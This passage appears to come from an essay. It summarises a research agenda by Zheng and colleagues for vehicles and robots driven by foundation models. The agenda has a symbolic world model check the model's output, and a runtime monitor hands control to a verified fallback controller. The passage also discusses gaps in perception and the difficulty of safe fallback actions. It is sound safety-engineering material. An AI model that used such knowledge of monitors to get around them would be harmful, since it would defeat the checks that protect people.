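The October 2026 agenda by Zheng and colleagues is more modest, and concerns cars, drones and robots that use foundation models (large, general-purpose models such as language models). They recommend that engineers stop trying to make the foundation model trustworthy enough to rely on. The model can suggest plans or describe a scene, but other software should check its output wherever a precise check is possible.

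Their design puts an explicit, symbolic world model between the foundation model and the controls. For a car, this might be a list of nearby objects with their positions, speeds and margins of error. Engineers can write rules about such a list, which they can't do for pixels. While the car is driving, a monitor switches from the neural controller to a simpler, verified one when the car is about to break a rule.

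This doesn't remove the problem of modelling the world. If the foundation model leaves a pedestrian off the list, the verified controller may drive on. Zheng and colleagues accept that errors in perception will carry over into the symbolic model.

Any monitor that hands over control also needs a safe backup action. A car can usually brake and a coding agent can usually stop, but an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records from one database to another may do more harm by stopping than by continuing. Engineers would have to design that task so that the software can pause or undo it at any point, whichever language model they use.
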